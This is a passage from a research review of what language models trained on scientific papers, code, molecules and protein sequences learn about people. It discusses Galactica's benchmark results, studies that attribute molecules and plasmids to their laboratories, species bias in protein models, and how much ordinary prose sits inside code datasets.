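| Average of 30 subjects, mostly on people and society | 51.4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 77.4 |
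| Average of 7 subjects on health, physics and computing | 54.3 | 58.6 | 59.8 | 70.7 |

The two averages cover the 37 subjects that Taylor and colleagues list separately from mathematics and the core sciences. Galactica was about a point behind Gopher in the seven technical subjects and more than 11 points behind in the other 30. So training on scientific text seems to have lowered Galactica's score on questions about people and society by roughly 10 points, compared with a general model that was its equal on technical questions. Galactica also trailed Chinchilla by more in the other 30 subjects (19 points) than in the technical ones (12 points). But the loss was small compared with what remained, since Galactica kept about three quarters of Gopher's score on those 30 subjects after the correction for guessing.

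Galactica trailed Gopher by 22 points in government and politics but by less than 8 in high-school psychology. The psychology gap may be smaller because medical papers cover some of the same topics as the psychology papers that the filter removed.

Contamination doesn't seem to explain the results. Taylor and colleagues removed test questions that shared a run of 13 words with the training data and recalculated the scores. Only one of 545 psychology questions matched, and one of 201 in sociology. US history lost more than half its questions, probably because they quote historical documents that also appear elsewhere, but its score only rose from 58.3% to 58.6%. This check would miss reworded questions, but it is more than many developers did at the time.

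The 120-billion-parameter version scored higher than the 30-billion-parameter version in all 37 subjects, including by 20 points in world religions. Both versions learned from the same data, so the smaller one had failed to learn a lot of it. A small model's low score in a subject is therefore weak evidence that the subject is missing from its training data.

The moral scenarios test is the exception. Each question describes two short scenes, and the model has to decide whether the narrator does something clearly wrong in the first, the second, both or neither. Galactica scored 24.2% on 895 questions, about what guessing would give, and the larger version did no better than the smaller one. Yet Galactica scored 56.6% on moral disputes, which covers the positions philosophers take in ethical debates. It may have learned ethics as an academic subject without learning how people judge an everyday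 situation. The awkward four-way format could also explain the low score, since Gopher and Chinchilla did badly too.

Galactica also knew some facts about places and particular people. Taylor and colleagues mention that it could name the capital of the Malaysian state of Sabah, which they attribute to sources such as Wikipedia, but they advise against using it for general knowledge. It could often supply the title and author of the paper a scientist would cite at a given point, especially if the paper was widely cited.

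### Implied meaning, sayings and judgement

Exam subjects mostly test factual knowledge. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, is better evidence of whether a model can work out what people mean or think. Taylor and colleagues tested the models on 57 of these tasks, most of them unrelated to science. Every model saw five solved examples, in a layout that did not appear in Galactica's training data. Averaged over all the questions, Galactica scored 48.7%, OPT 43.4% and BLOOM 42.6%. The eight tasks below have the most to do with people.

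| Task (% correct) | What the model has to do | OPT | BLOOM | Galactica 30B | Galactica 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicatures | Decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no | 49.6 | 53.7 | 59.4 | 69.9 |
| Intent recognition | Classify a command to a digital assistant | 79.2 | 89.5 | 87.8 | 89.5 |
| TimeDial | Fill in a sensible time in a conversation | 22.2 | 24.4 | 39.9 | 40.8 |
| Causal judgment | Say what most people would call the cause | 55.3 | 54.7 | 49.5 | 51.1 |
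| Moral permissibility | Say what most people would find acceptable | 54.4 | 57.0 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Movie recommendation | Pick a film for someone who liked certain others | 52.6 | 49.4 | 31.6 | 36.8 |
| English proverbs | Match a story to a proverb | 20.6 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 17.7 |
| Understanding fables | Pick the moral of a fable | 19.6 | 24.9 | 28.0 | 20.1 |

The most impressive result is on Implicatures. If someone asks "Are you coming tonight?" and the answer is "I have an exam at eight tomorrow", the model has to recognise that this means no. Guessing gives 50%, so Galactica's 69.9% is what a model would score if it knew about two answers in five and guessed the rest. OPT and BLOOM scored close to 50%.

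In intent recognition, a model has to name the type of a command, such as a request to add a song to a playlist or to book a restaurant. A model given five examples can do this from the key words, without working out what the person is thinking. BLOOM and Galactica both scored 89.5%.

All three models did badly on the tasks closest to predicting people's judgements. Causal judgment and moral permissibility both require a yes or a no, and Galactica scored within about a point of 50% on each, while OPT and BLOOM scored a few points higher. On movie recommendation, OPT and BLOOM, the general models, beat Galactica by 13 to 16 points. This makes sense, because people often discuss their favorite films on the web and rarely do so in journals.

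The low scores on proverbs and fables are only weak evidence that papers don't teach folk wisdom. The proverb test appears to have only 34 questions, since all the published scores are multiples of 1/34, so a single question is worth about three percentage points. On fables, the highest score was 28.0%, from the smaller Galactica. Both tasks were also too hard for general models of that size.

The BIG-bench comparison has the same weakness as the MMLU one. BLOOM scored 1.3% on a yes-or-no task about spotting anachronisms, where random guessing would score about 50%. Taylor and colleagues did not include Gopher or Chinchilla in their BIG-bench results, so Galactica's overall lead may partly reflect OPT and BLOOM's trouble with the format. Galactica's score on implicatures doesn't depend on how well the other models did.

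### Did the papers teach it?

Galactica had seen questions about people before anyone tested it. Taylor and colleagues added 358 million tokens of questions and tasks to the pretraining data, all converted to a standard text format. Much of this concerned molecules, medicine and school science, but some of it had little to do with science:

| Dataset | Examples | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 29,502 | Reading questions from English exams for Chinese school pupils |
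| Wizard of Wikipedia | 18,246 | Conversations about topics covered in Wikipedia |
| CommonsenseQA | 9,644 | Multiple-choice questions about everyday life |
| Advising | 495 | Conversations between students and academic advisers |

Together these four come to about 17 million tokens, or one in every 6,000 in the corpus, but their effect could be out of proportion to their size. Taylor and colleagues added the questions because they suspected that smaller models had seen too few test-style questions to show all they know. They acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of these examples from that of the scientific corpus, and that it remains unclear whether such a corpus alone can produce general language ability.

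How much this matters depends on the test. The added questions can't have taught Galactica much about US foreign policy or sociology, because hardly any of them deal with those subjects. They probably taught it how to answer multiple-choice questions, which helps explain why it didn't need solved examples, while the facts came from Wikipedia, textbooks and papers. But the added questions and conversations did give Galactica practice in the skill that the implicatures task measures. RACE is full of short stories about families, friends and schools, with questions about what a character felt or meant, and the conversations show how people respond to each other. Implicatures is therefore both Galactica's best result on understanding people and the one that can least confidently be credited to papers.

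CommonsenseQA can no longer be used to test Galactica, since a good score might only reflect training on its questions. Training a second version without the added questions would have been a cleaner experiment. Taylor and colleagues made a similar comparison when they trained 6.7-billion-weight models on two ways of writing citations to see which worked better.

### Stereotypes and popular misconceptions

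Taylor and colleagues ran CrowS-Pairs, on which a neutral model scores 50, on Galactica, OPT and a version of GPT-3.

| Topic | Galactica 120B | OPT | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 51.6 | 62.9 | 61.6 |
| Gender | 51.9 | 65.7 | 62.6 |
| Physical appearance | 58.7 | 76.2 | 74.6 |
| Race | 59.9 | 68.6 | 64.7 |
| Social and economic status | 65.7 | 76.2 | 73.8 |
| Disability | 66.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
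| Religion | 67.6 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
| Age | 69.0 | 67.8 | 64.4 |
| Sexual orientation | 77.4 | 78.6 | 76.2 |
| Overall | 60.5 | 69.5 | 67.2 |

Galactica was almost neutral on gender and nationality. On religion, age and sexual orientation it was about as stereotyped as OPT, differing by only one sentence pair in each category. StarCoder had a similar overall score (61.9) and was also nearly neutral on gender but strongly stereotyped on religion and sexual orientation. These results are strikingly similar for models trained on such different restricted corpora. Either these prejudices are common enough to reach a model through almost any human writing, or the sentence pairs favor the stereotype for another reason, such as one version using more familiar wording.

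Galactica's stereotype score on StereoSet was 56.2, compared with 59.9 for OPT and 60.8 for GPT-3. It was about as good as OPT at telling meaningful sentences from senseless ones (75.0 against 74.8), so poor language ability doesn't explain the difference. Taylor and colleagues think that OPT learned more discriminatory associations because much of its training data came from Reddit. Galactica also wrote less offensive text than the other models when continuing the openings of 5,000 sentences, even when the openings were offensive.

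TruthfulQA is harder to interpret. Its 817 questions are about things many people wrongly believe, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, and the popular mistake is usually among the options. The three smallest Galactica models all scored 19%, the 30-billion version 24% and the largest 26%, while OPT scored 21% and BLOOM 19%. Random guessing would score a little over 20%. Taylor and colleagues conclude that carelessly chosen training data is not the only reason language models do badly on this test. A low score can mean that a model has learned what people mistakenly believe, which is a kind of knowledge about people, or that it knows nothing about the topic. We can't tell from the total scores which was true of Galactica.

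### Models trained on papers alone

Galactica's training data also included Wikipedia articles and added questions, so its results don't isolate what a model learns from papers alone. Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues (2022), at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, came closer with much smaller models in *Foundation Models of Scientific Knowledge for Chemistry*. They collected 53 million articles and abstracts, mostly by searching for over a thousand chemistry terms, and trained 28 models on them, the largest with 1.47 billion weights. They also gave the models several general tests, which is unusual for this kind of work, and compared them with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages.

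Three of the general tests are informative. PIQA gives an everyday practical goal and two methods, only one of which would work. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage from a novel, which people can guess only after reading the whole passage. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles. The researchers scored LAMBADA and WikiText by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

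| Test | GPT-2, largest | Best chemistry model trained on all the papers |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (share correct, 0.50 is guessing) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| LAMBADA (perplexity) | 10.6 | 30.4 |
| WikiText (perplexity) | 20.4 | 33.1 |
| Abstracts of biomedical papers (perplexity) | 42.3 | 23.0 |

The chemistry model predicted scientific abstracts much better than GPT-2 and novels much worse. It scored above chance on PIQA, so it had learned a little practical common sense from chemistry papers, but even the smallest GPT-2 scored higher (0.63) with a small fraction of the weights. Models trained on full papers predicted novels better than those trained on abstracts (perplexity 72.5 against 250.9). Horawalavithana and colleagues suggest this is because full papers contain more varied language.

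They also report that some of their models beat GPT-2 on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which requires using common sense to work out whom or what a pronoun refers to. This advantage is probably an illusion. Many models scored either exactly 0.63 or exactly 0.37, which add up to 1, as would happen if each model gave the same answer to every question. The top scorers included models with a perplexity above 80,000 on LAMBADA, meaning that they could barely predict how an ordinary passage would end. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, shows the same pattern, with many scores of 0.62 or 0.38.

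BioMedLM is almost twice as large, with 2.7 billion weights, and learned only from biomedical abstracts and articles. Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024), in *BioMedLM*, report that after fine-tuning it scored 54.7% on questions from the American medical licensing exam, while GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size, scored 37.7%. All their tests were biomedical, so its common sense is unknown. They also fine-tuned it to answer questions from patients, and its answers have a recognisable bedside manner, with lines like "Your healthcare provider will recommend the treatment that's right for you". But that tone came from the fine-tuning data, more than 53,000 questions and answers from health advice pages and Wikipedia. According to Bolton and colleagues, the base model was poorly suited to answering questions because it had only learned to continue papers.

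Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained larger models, the FORGE family, on papers from every field (Yin, Dash and colleagues, 2023). These models have up to 22.4 billion weights and were trained on up to 257 billion tokens of text. The family also includes six smaller models with 1.44 billion weights each, every one trained on a single area of research. Forge-soc, apparently the social science model, was trained on 90 billion tokens, more than twice as many as any of the other five. The physics model had 32 billion and the materials science model 15 billion. A large share of the text in a corpus of scientific papers can therefore be about people. Galactica's developers filtered some of this text out, but a developer who collects all available papers will include it.

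Another group from the same laboratory trained MatGPT, with up to 6.7 billion weights, on 15 billion tokens of materials science. In *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier*, Yin, Bose and colleagues ran common question-answering tests on it to check whether it could generalise without web text, though they were mainly interested in predicting the properties of materials.

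Many of the other models in this category are descendants of BERT, an early language model from Google. They learn by filling in words hidden in a text, so they are good at classifying documents but can't hold a conversation. *SciBERT* (2019) introduced one of the first to learn from scientific text, and the survey *AMMU* (2021) lists several more that learned from scratch on biomedical papers, including PubMedBERT. In *The Diminishing Returns of Masked Language Models to Science* (2022), Hong, Ajith and colleagues trained a larger model of this type on up to 225 billion tokens and found that extra size and data often brought little or no improvement on scientific tasks. Developers have kept making models of both kinds. *MediSwift* (2024) describes one that learned only from biomedical papers and abstracts, *Exploring the Benefits of Domain-Pretraining of Generative Large Language Models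 for Chemistry* (2024) a set for chemistry, and *SciLaD* (2025) a BERT-style model trained on a new collection of scientific texts. Researchers still use versions of PubMedBERT, for example to sort medical abstracts in *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026).

Most tests of these models are scientific. *A Comprehensive Survey of Scientific Large Language Models and Their Applications* (2024) lists the usual ones for general science models as finding the names of things in a text, identifying how they are related, answering questions and classifying papers. A developer who wants a tool for sorting abstracts has no reason to check whether it knows everyday things about people, such as what guests bring to a birthday party. CrowS-Pairs, at least, would be easy to run on PubMedBERT and its relatives, because it was designed for models that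 fill in hidden words.

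## What do models of molecules and proteins reveal about the people behind the data?

StarCoderBase and Galactica learned English from their training data, so researchers could test them with exam questions and stories. A model trained only on molecules or proteins is given no sentences, but its data still reflects human decisions, such as which organisms biologists studied. Researchers have recovered some of those decisions from the data, though this doesn't mean that a model trained on that data knows anything about people.

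### What these models receive as input

Chemists often write a molecule as a SMILES string, a line of text in which letters stand for atoms and other symbols mark bonds, branches and rings. The string for ethanol, the alcohol in wine, is CCO, which stands for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom and leaves out the hydrogen atoms. A language model can learn from such strings by predicting the next symbol.

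Many simpler models represent a molecule by its fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros. To make a circular fingerprint, a program starts at each atom and records the pattern of atoms around it, usually up to two bonds away. It assigns each pattern a position on a list of, say, 2,048 places and writes a one there. Molecules that share many patterns therefore have similar fingerprints.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each of the 20 standard kinds as a single letter. Protein language models treat the chain as a sentence and each amino acid as a token, as the review *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* explains.

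None of these models can answer a question in words. A fingerprint model accepts only ones and zeros. A protein model's vocabulary is little more than the amino acid letters, so it would treat the name MARY as methionine, alanine, arginine and tyrosine. Researchers instead compare the probabilities a model gives to different sequences, or train a classifier to predict a label, such as the author of a paper, from the molecule.

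Some general models have learned from sequences as well as text. Taylor and colleagues included half a million proteins in Galactica's training data. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly predicted the next amino acid in little-studied proteins 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time after Tu shuffled the sequences. Claude did better than every open protein language model in the comparison. A model like this learned to discuss people from the text in its training data, not from the sequences.

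### Recognising a chemist from a molecule

Andrew Blevins and Ian Quigley, who founded the drug discovery company Leash Bio, once heard an experienced chemist, glancing at some compounds, call one "a Stuart Schreiber molecule", after a well-known chemist. They wondered whether a model could also link molecules to chemists. Their study, *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (2025), is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioners.

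They used ChEMBL, a public database of measurements of how molecules affect proteins and other biological targets. They linked each molecule to everyone who wrote the paper reporting it, and kept the 1,815 authors with more than 600 molecules and more than 30 papers. They then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The classifier took a molecule's fingerprint and gave a probability for each author.

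Chemists often publish long series of near-identical molecules, so a random division of the data would put close copies in both the training and test sets. Blevins and Quigley reduced this problem with a scaffold split, which puts all molecules with the same scaffold in the same set. A molecule's scaffold is its rings and the links between them, without the side chains.

| Guesses allowed | Fingerprint classifier | Baseline using only how often each author appears |
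|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 68% | 0.33% |

A guess counted as correct if it named any author of the paper, so papers that listed several of the 1,815 authors were easier to get right. Even so, the gap is far too large to be explained by luck.

Some authors were much easier to recognise than others. The model's first guess was right for 75.5% of the test molecules from Carrie Haskell-Luevano, whose work includes large ring-shaped molecules made from unusual amino acids, and for 68.1% of those from Brian Blagg, many of whose molecules resemble the natural antibiotic novobiocin. When Blevins and Quigley trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each author, some of the classifiers did little better than chance.

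Some of the people named on a paper, such as biologists, did not design its molecules. Blevins and Quigley treat each name as a stand-in for a laboratory or its leader, so "chemist style" here mostly means a group's favourite starting structures, reactions and protein targets.

The scaffold split is also fairly lenient, because two scaffolds may differ by a single atom. According to Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat*, Leash Bio tests its own models more strictly, on molecules whose building blocks neither appear in the training data nor closely resemble any that do. The author classifier would probably do worse on that test. Leash Bio also has a commercial interest in the result, because it trains its models on private measurements and compares them with models trained on public data. But Blevins and Quigley released their code and data,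 so others can check the work.

### Predicting drug activity from authorship

In their second experiment, Blevins and Quigley tried to predict whether a molecule would be active against a particular protein. They counted it as active if it worked at a concentration of about one micromolar or less, which was true of roughly a quarter of the examples. One model received the molecule's fingerprint and a code identifying the protein. Another received the same protein code, with the 1,815 author probabilities from the first experiment in place of the fingerprint.

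They compared the models by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen active example higher than a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They also measured average precision, which rewards a model for ranking active examples near the top. Random guessing scores about 0.25 on that measure because about a quarter of the examples are active.

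| Information given to the model | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guesses) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Molecular weight and protein | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Fingerprint and protein | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities, fingerprint and protein | 0.658 | 0.415 |

The author model achieved 97% of the fingerprint model's gain over chance on AUROC and 83% of its gain on average precision. Blevins and Quigley conclude that a model can do well on this data by learning "the sociology of the dataset". If a laboratory has spent years on one receptor, a molecule in its style probably acts on that receptor, so a model can predict the activity without learning why the molecule works.

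Neither model was very good, though. An AUROC of 0.656 means ranking a positive example above a negative one about two times in three, and the scores varied by about 0.065 between the five random splits of the data. Authorship can therefore predict as well as a weak chemical model, but a stronger model might use structure in ways that authorship can't replace.

It is also unclear how much of the result came from the protein code alone. Some proteins have more known active molecules than others, so the code could help even a model that had no information about the molecule. The results section describes the weak baseline as molecular weight plus protein, which would show that the code adds little, but the appendix describes it as molecular weight alone. Blevins and Quigley mention a check in which they shuffled the proteins but don't report the results.

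The biggest problem is that the author probabilities contain a lot of chemical information. Blevins and Quigley reconstructed individual fingerprint entries from the probabilities with a median AUROC of about 0.9. This makes sense, because a molecule that looks 60% like the work of one peptide laboratory and 20% like another's is probably a peptide. The activity model therefore received approximate information about the structure, even though the structure itself was not an input.

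Blevins and Quigley take this as evidence that chemistry and chemist style are tightly entangled in public data. But the activity model may also have learned some ordinary chemistry from the blurred description, so we can't tell from its score how much it relied on people's habits. Blevins and Quigley recommend testing models on laboratories absent from the training data, which would help separate learned chemistry from reliance on those habits, but they didn't report such a test.

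### Authors and dates in other data

In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) looked for the same effect in five materials datasets, covering solar cells, batteries, light-emitting molecules and two kinds of stability in metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals. For each dataset, Jablonka trained one model to predict a property from a chemical description. A second model used the same description to predict who had published the material, in which journal and when. A third predicted the property from the second model's predictions alone.

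Models could infer a good deal about who published a material, and when, from its chemical description. For the light-emitting molecules, author prediction was 55% accurate among the 1,000 most prolific authors. For one set of porous crystals, predictions of the publication year were off by about two years on average. Dates may be predictable because research fashions change and journals prefer good results. But Jablonka divided the entries at random, so materials from one paper could appear in both training and test data, which makes authors easier to recognise than in a scaffold split.

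The evidence that models can turn these guesses into good property predictions is weaker than it looks. In predicting whether a solar cell was among the top 10% for efficiency, the model using guessed publication details was right 90.0% of the time and the chemical model 89.9%, but always answering "no" would also be right about 90% of the time. The same applies to heat stability in the porous crystals, where the scores were 90.1% and 92.3%. Jablonka used a baseline of random guesses in proportion to the sizes of the two groups, which is right only about 82% of the time, and warns that the result depends on the measure. For batteries, predictions from publication details were no better than always predicting the average.

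The light-emitting molecules provide better evidence. Publication details predicted the colour of their light better than a simple baseline did, but worse than the chemical description did. The real publication details apparently worked about as well as the guessed ones, which matters because a real author's name, unlike a set of predicted probabilities, contains no hidden description of the molecule.

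Engineered DNA shows even more clearly who made it. Biologists often put new genes into cells using plasmids, small rings of DNA, and many share theirs through a repository called Addgene. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a network on these plasmids, and it identified the correct laboratory 48% of the time. Laboratories were usually identifiable by a combination of common design choices rather than by any single feature. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* attributes such choices to a designer's training, experience, habits and resources.

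Researchers later set this problem as a public competition. Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*, report that the winning entry chose the right answer from 1,314 options 81.9% of the time and included it in its first ten guesses 94.9% of the time. One option grouped all the laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids. Competitors received some basic information about each plasmid as well as its DNA, so the accuracy may not come from the sequence alone.

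### Protein models and well-studied species

In all these studies, researchers trained the model on examples labeled with their author or laboratory. Protein language models pick up slight traces of human choices without such labels.

Many proteins differ slightly between species but usually do the same job. In *Re-examining Metrics for Success in Machine Learning*, Ding (2024) collected 7,545 sequences of 203 proteins from 133 species and calculated the probability that two families of models, ProGen2 and ESM2, assigned to each sequence. The fruit fly's version was more probable than the roundworm's 92% of the time, though there is no biological reason for fruit fly proteins to be consistently better. Ding and Jacob Steinhardt also describe the effect in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling*.

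Not every species has every protein, so Ding ranked the species with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each time two species had a version of the same protein, the more probable version won the match. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

In the largest ProGen2 model, the species at the 75th percentile of the ranking was 510 points ahead of the species at the 25th, so it should win about 95% of the time. In the largest ESM2 model, the gap was 220 points, for an expected win rate of nearly 80%.

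The number of sequences a species has in Swiss-Prot, a database that experts check, explained little of this. Its rank correlation with the ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.22 for ProGen2 and 0.26 for ESM2. But related species have similar proteins, so a model that sees many mouse proteins also gets practice on those of other rodents. Ding therefore calculated an effective count for each species *i* by adding up the sequences from every species *j*, with less weight for distant relatives:

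effective count of *i* = sum over *j* of (sequences from *j* × e^(−d(i,j)/α))

Here d(i,j) is the time since the two species last had a common ancestor, and α sets how quickly the weight falls. With these counts, the correlations rose to 0.73 and 0.61.

The counts reflect what biologists chose to study. Arcadia Science, a biology research company, notes that the public databases grew without a plan to sample evolution evenly. ESM2's developers tried to balance the data by grouping similar sequences and sampling from the groups, but much of the bias remained. Ding suggests one likely reason is that each group's representative is chosen first for the quality of its annotation and then for whether it comes from a model organism, a species biologists use as a standard subject.

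The bias also affects the proteins that the models are used to design. Ding used ProGen2 to redesign proteins by repeatedly proposing mutations and favouring versions that the model scored as more probable. When the starting protein came from a heat-loving microbe, 63% of the designs had a lower predicted melting temperature, and in a third of those cases the drop was over 20°C. Many designs were more than 90% similar to the mammalian version. Another program predicted these temperatures, but experiments have confirmed that the mammalian versions melt at lower temperatures. When Ding corrected the model's scores for the species bias, the average drop shrank from 26°C to 18°C, which suggests that the bias caused part of the drop.

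Later work found similar problems in individual proteins. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025), in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference*, compared models' predictions about mutations with 217 laboratory datasets. The models did badly on proteins they assigned a low probability, and the larger ones also did worse on those they assigned an extremely high one. The training sequences that most influenced a protein's probability tended to be its close relatives. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, found that ESM models place viral proteins, which are scarce in the training data, between ordinary cellular proteins and random sequences. In *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), a text model trained to describe proteins made mistakes biased towards the best-represented organisms,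 especially humans. Human proteins can teach a model about human biology, but not about what people think or want.

### When does a trace become knowledge?

People's choices leave patterns in scientific data, and a model can learn those patterns without learning that people caused them. From sequences alone, a model can't distinguish a world where biologists prefer to study fruit flies from one where fruit flies are unusually common. Ding attributed the pattern to people because he knew how scientists had built the databases.

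The classifier in Blevins and Quigley's study learned to sort molecular fingerprints into 1,815 groups, one per chemist, because the researchers labeled each training molecule with its chemist. The calculation would have been the same if the labels had been factories. Neither this study nor Jablonka's tested a pretrained model, since both trained decision trees from scratch.

A model pretrained on molecules might pick up chemists' habits, because knowing which fragments tend to occur together helps it predict the next symbol. Researchers could test this by training one classifier to recognise authors from the model's activations and another to recognise them from molecular fingerprints. If the activations worked better, pretraining would have made those habits easier to detect, though the model still might not connect them with people.

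These experiments come closest to showing recognition, one of the four kinds of knowledge about people. A classifier trained on labelled examples can identify the laboratory that probably made a molecule or plasmid, which is useful to an investigator.

Predicting what chemists will do is a harder test. The activity model benefited from laboratories' habit of returning to the same proteins, but it only had to predict whether a molecule worked. Researchers could train a model on molecules published before a certain year, then have it predict which protein each laboratory would study next, or which molecules a laboratory would make for a protein new to it. If the model did better than a baseline that assumes each laboratory will carry on as before, it would have learned something about how particular people behave, even without any training on English text.

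Recognising laboratories takes little computation once someone supplies the labels. The third-placed team in the DNA competition used no neural network, and its method took about 40 minutes to train and run on a single processor core. A developer who wanted an AI that couldn't recognise laboratories would find it easier to withhold their names than to remove the patterns that identify them.

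## How much comes from the ordinary language inside technical data?

Programmers explain their code in ordinary language so that people can understand it, and a model pretrained on code learns to predict these explanations along with the code itself. StarCoderBase could have learned much of what it knows about people this way, and Galactica could have done the same from papers and encyclopedia articles. Whether they did depends on how much ordinary language their data contained and how much a model needs to learn about people.

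### Where people write in a code repository

Suppose a programmer writes a program that reminds people of birthdays. A comment might explain that most users want a week's notice. A documentation string, which is a description at the start of a function, might warn other programmers not to send reminders at night. The identifiers might include "days_until_party" and "favourite_aunt", and the program might show its users the message "Don't forget to buy a present!" If the programmer deleted the comment and the description and replaced every identifier with a random string, the program would run the same way. For a model trained on this stripped version, the message to users would be the only clue left about what guests bring to a birthday party.

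More language surrounds the code. Most projects have a README, a file that introduces the project to newcomers. Programmers attach a short message to each change they make, called a commit message, and they discuss bugs with users. Scientists keep notebooks with explanations next to the code, and many projects include web pages. Li and colleagues list the size of each of these parts in StarCoderBase's data:

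| Part of the data | What it contains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown files | READMEs and other documentation | 9.8% |
| Bug discussions | Conversations between users and programmers | 7.1% |
| Code changes | Commit messages, with the code before and after | 4.2% |
| HTML files | Web pages, including their formatting codes | 3.8% |
| Notebooks | Explanations, code and results | 1.7% |
| LaTeX and reStructuredText files | Papers, manuals and similar documents | 1.1% |
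| Everything else | Mostly source code, with its comments, identifiers and messages to users | 72.3% |

The StarCoder paper estimates that natural language makes up roughly 20% of the training tokens, counting Markdown, bug discussions, notebooks and HTML. By file size, these make up 22.4% of the training data, or 23% if their rounded shares are added. Their share of tokens may differ a little from their share of file size.

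Some of that 22.4% isn't prose. READMEs are full of commands for the reader to copy, and the HTML filter only required a fifth of each file to be visible text. But the estimate leaves out commit messages, LaTeX documents and every comment in the source code. Li and colleagues don't count the comments, so the best clue comes from *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier model by the same collaboration, trained on Python, Java and JavaScript. About 80% of the Python and Java files in that model's training data had at least one comment, as did 55% of the JavaScript files. If, for illustration, comments made up a tenth of the characters in StarCoderBase's source code, they would add another 7 percentage points, so 22.4% could easily be too low.

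The cleaning process also favoured conversation between people. Li and colleagues deleted messages from bots, which removed 17% of the events in the bug discussions. They treated the number of participants as a sign of quality, so they kept conversations between two or more people and dropped many that one person had written alone. They also removed discussions that were not in English, which left about 31 million. These are sensible ways to get good training data, but they are the opposite of what someone would do to build a model that knew little about people.

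The source files also contain many programmers' names. To build a tool for hiding personal details, Li and colleagues paid crowd workers to mark them in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. The workers found about 5,900 names, more than half of them in licence headers, the notices at the top of a file that state who wrote it and how others may use it. The sample contains more names than ordinary files would, because the team chose over half of the files for being likely to contain secret keys, email addresses or similar details.

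### How much text this adds up to

If a fifth of the trillion tokens StarCoderBase was trained on were ordinary language, that would be 200 billion tokens. Taylor and colleagues give the size of GPT-3's corpus as at least 300 billion tokens. By this rough count, StarCoderBase, though known as a code model, was trained on up to two thirds as much ordinary language as GPT-3, a general model.

StarCoderBase still scored much lower than the larger LLaMA model on MMLU, so the number of tokens can't be the only factor. The prose in its training data is mostly about software. Thousands of bug reports may teach a model how people complain, apologise and thank each other, but they contain little about history or marriage. GPT-3's corpus was more varied because most of it came from the web.

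Galactica trained on much less general text but went through it several times. Its corpus included 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, about 6 million articles. Training covered 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 passes through the corpus, so the model read roughly 21 billion tokens of Wikipedia. That equals only about 7% of GPT-3's corpus, and a model learns less from a fourth reading of an article than from a new one. But the extra passes helped Galactica predict unseen text, which it kept getting better at through four passes. The largest version began to get worse only at the start of the fifth. Galactica's BIG-bench scores showed no decline after four passes.

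Even Galactica's molecular data contained sentences. Its record for one human collagen, for example, gives the amino acid sequence, then the gene, the organism ("Homo sapiens (Human)"), a paragraph about the protein's role in cartilage and the growth of the skeleton, and a citation with a researcher's surname. Taylor and colleagues included such records because they wanted the model to connect sequences with descriptions. This text is about bodies rather than what people think or want, so it probably matters less than Wikipedia for knowledge about people. A developer could remove it, but the model would then not learn to connect sequences with descriptions.

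### How little a model needs

The best evidence that a small share of the data can matter comes from foreign languages. Researchers had noticed that models trained only on English were surprisingly good at tasks in other languages. To find out why, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, looked for foreign text in the data. (This is Terra Blevins, not the Andrew Blevins of the chemistry study.)

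"Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models" estimates how much text in other languages appears in six widely used English corpora, including Wikipedia, a collection of books and several collections of web pages. A language identification program classified every line of five corpora and a 14% sample of the largest. A line counted as non-English if the program was at least 60% confident. Each corpus contained an estimated 300,000 to 406 million tokens of other languages, with higher shares in those that came from the web. Even C4, a web corpus already filtered to remove other languages, contained a good deal of foreign text.

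The program made mistakes, so the researchers also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most did contain foreign language, but some were English dialogue in dialect, such as a line about "buzzards circlin ova dem trees". In the corpus of stories, 55 of the 200 flagged lines were entirely in English. The estimates are therefore rough, particularly for fiction.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested three English models, BERT, RoBERTa (a later model of the same type) and T5 (trained on the C4 dataset), on about 50 languages. Other languages made up about 0.78% of RoBERTa's training data and 0.22% of T5's, and no single foreign language exceeded 0.15% of any model's data. In one test, the models filled in hidden parts of Wikipedia articles. BERT's error was 2.51 bits per character higher than that of models deliberately trained on many languages, but RoBERTa's was only 0.87 higher.

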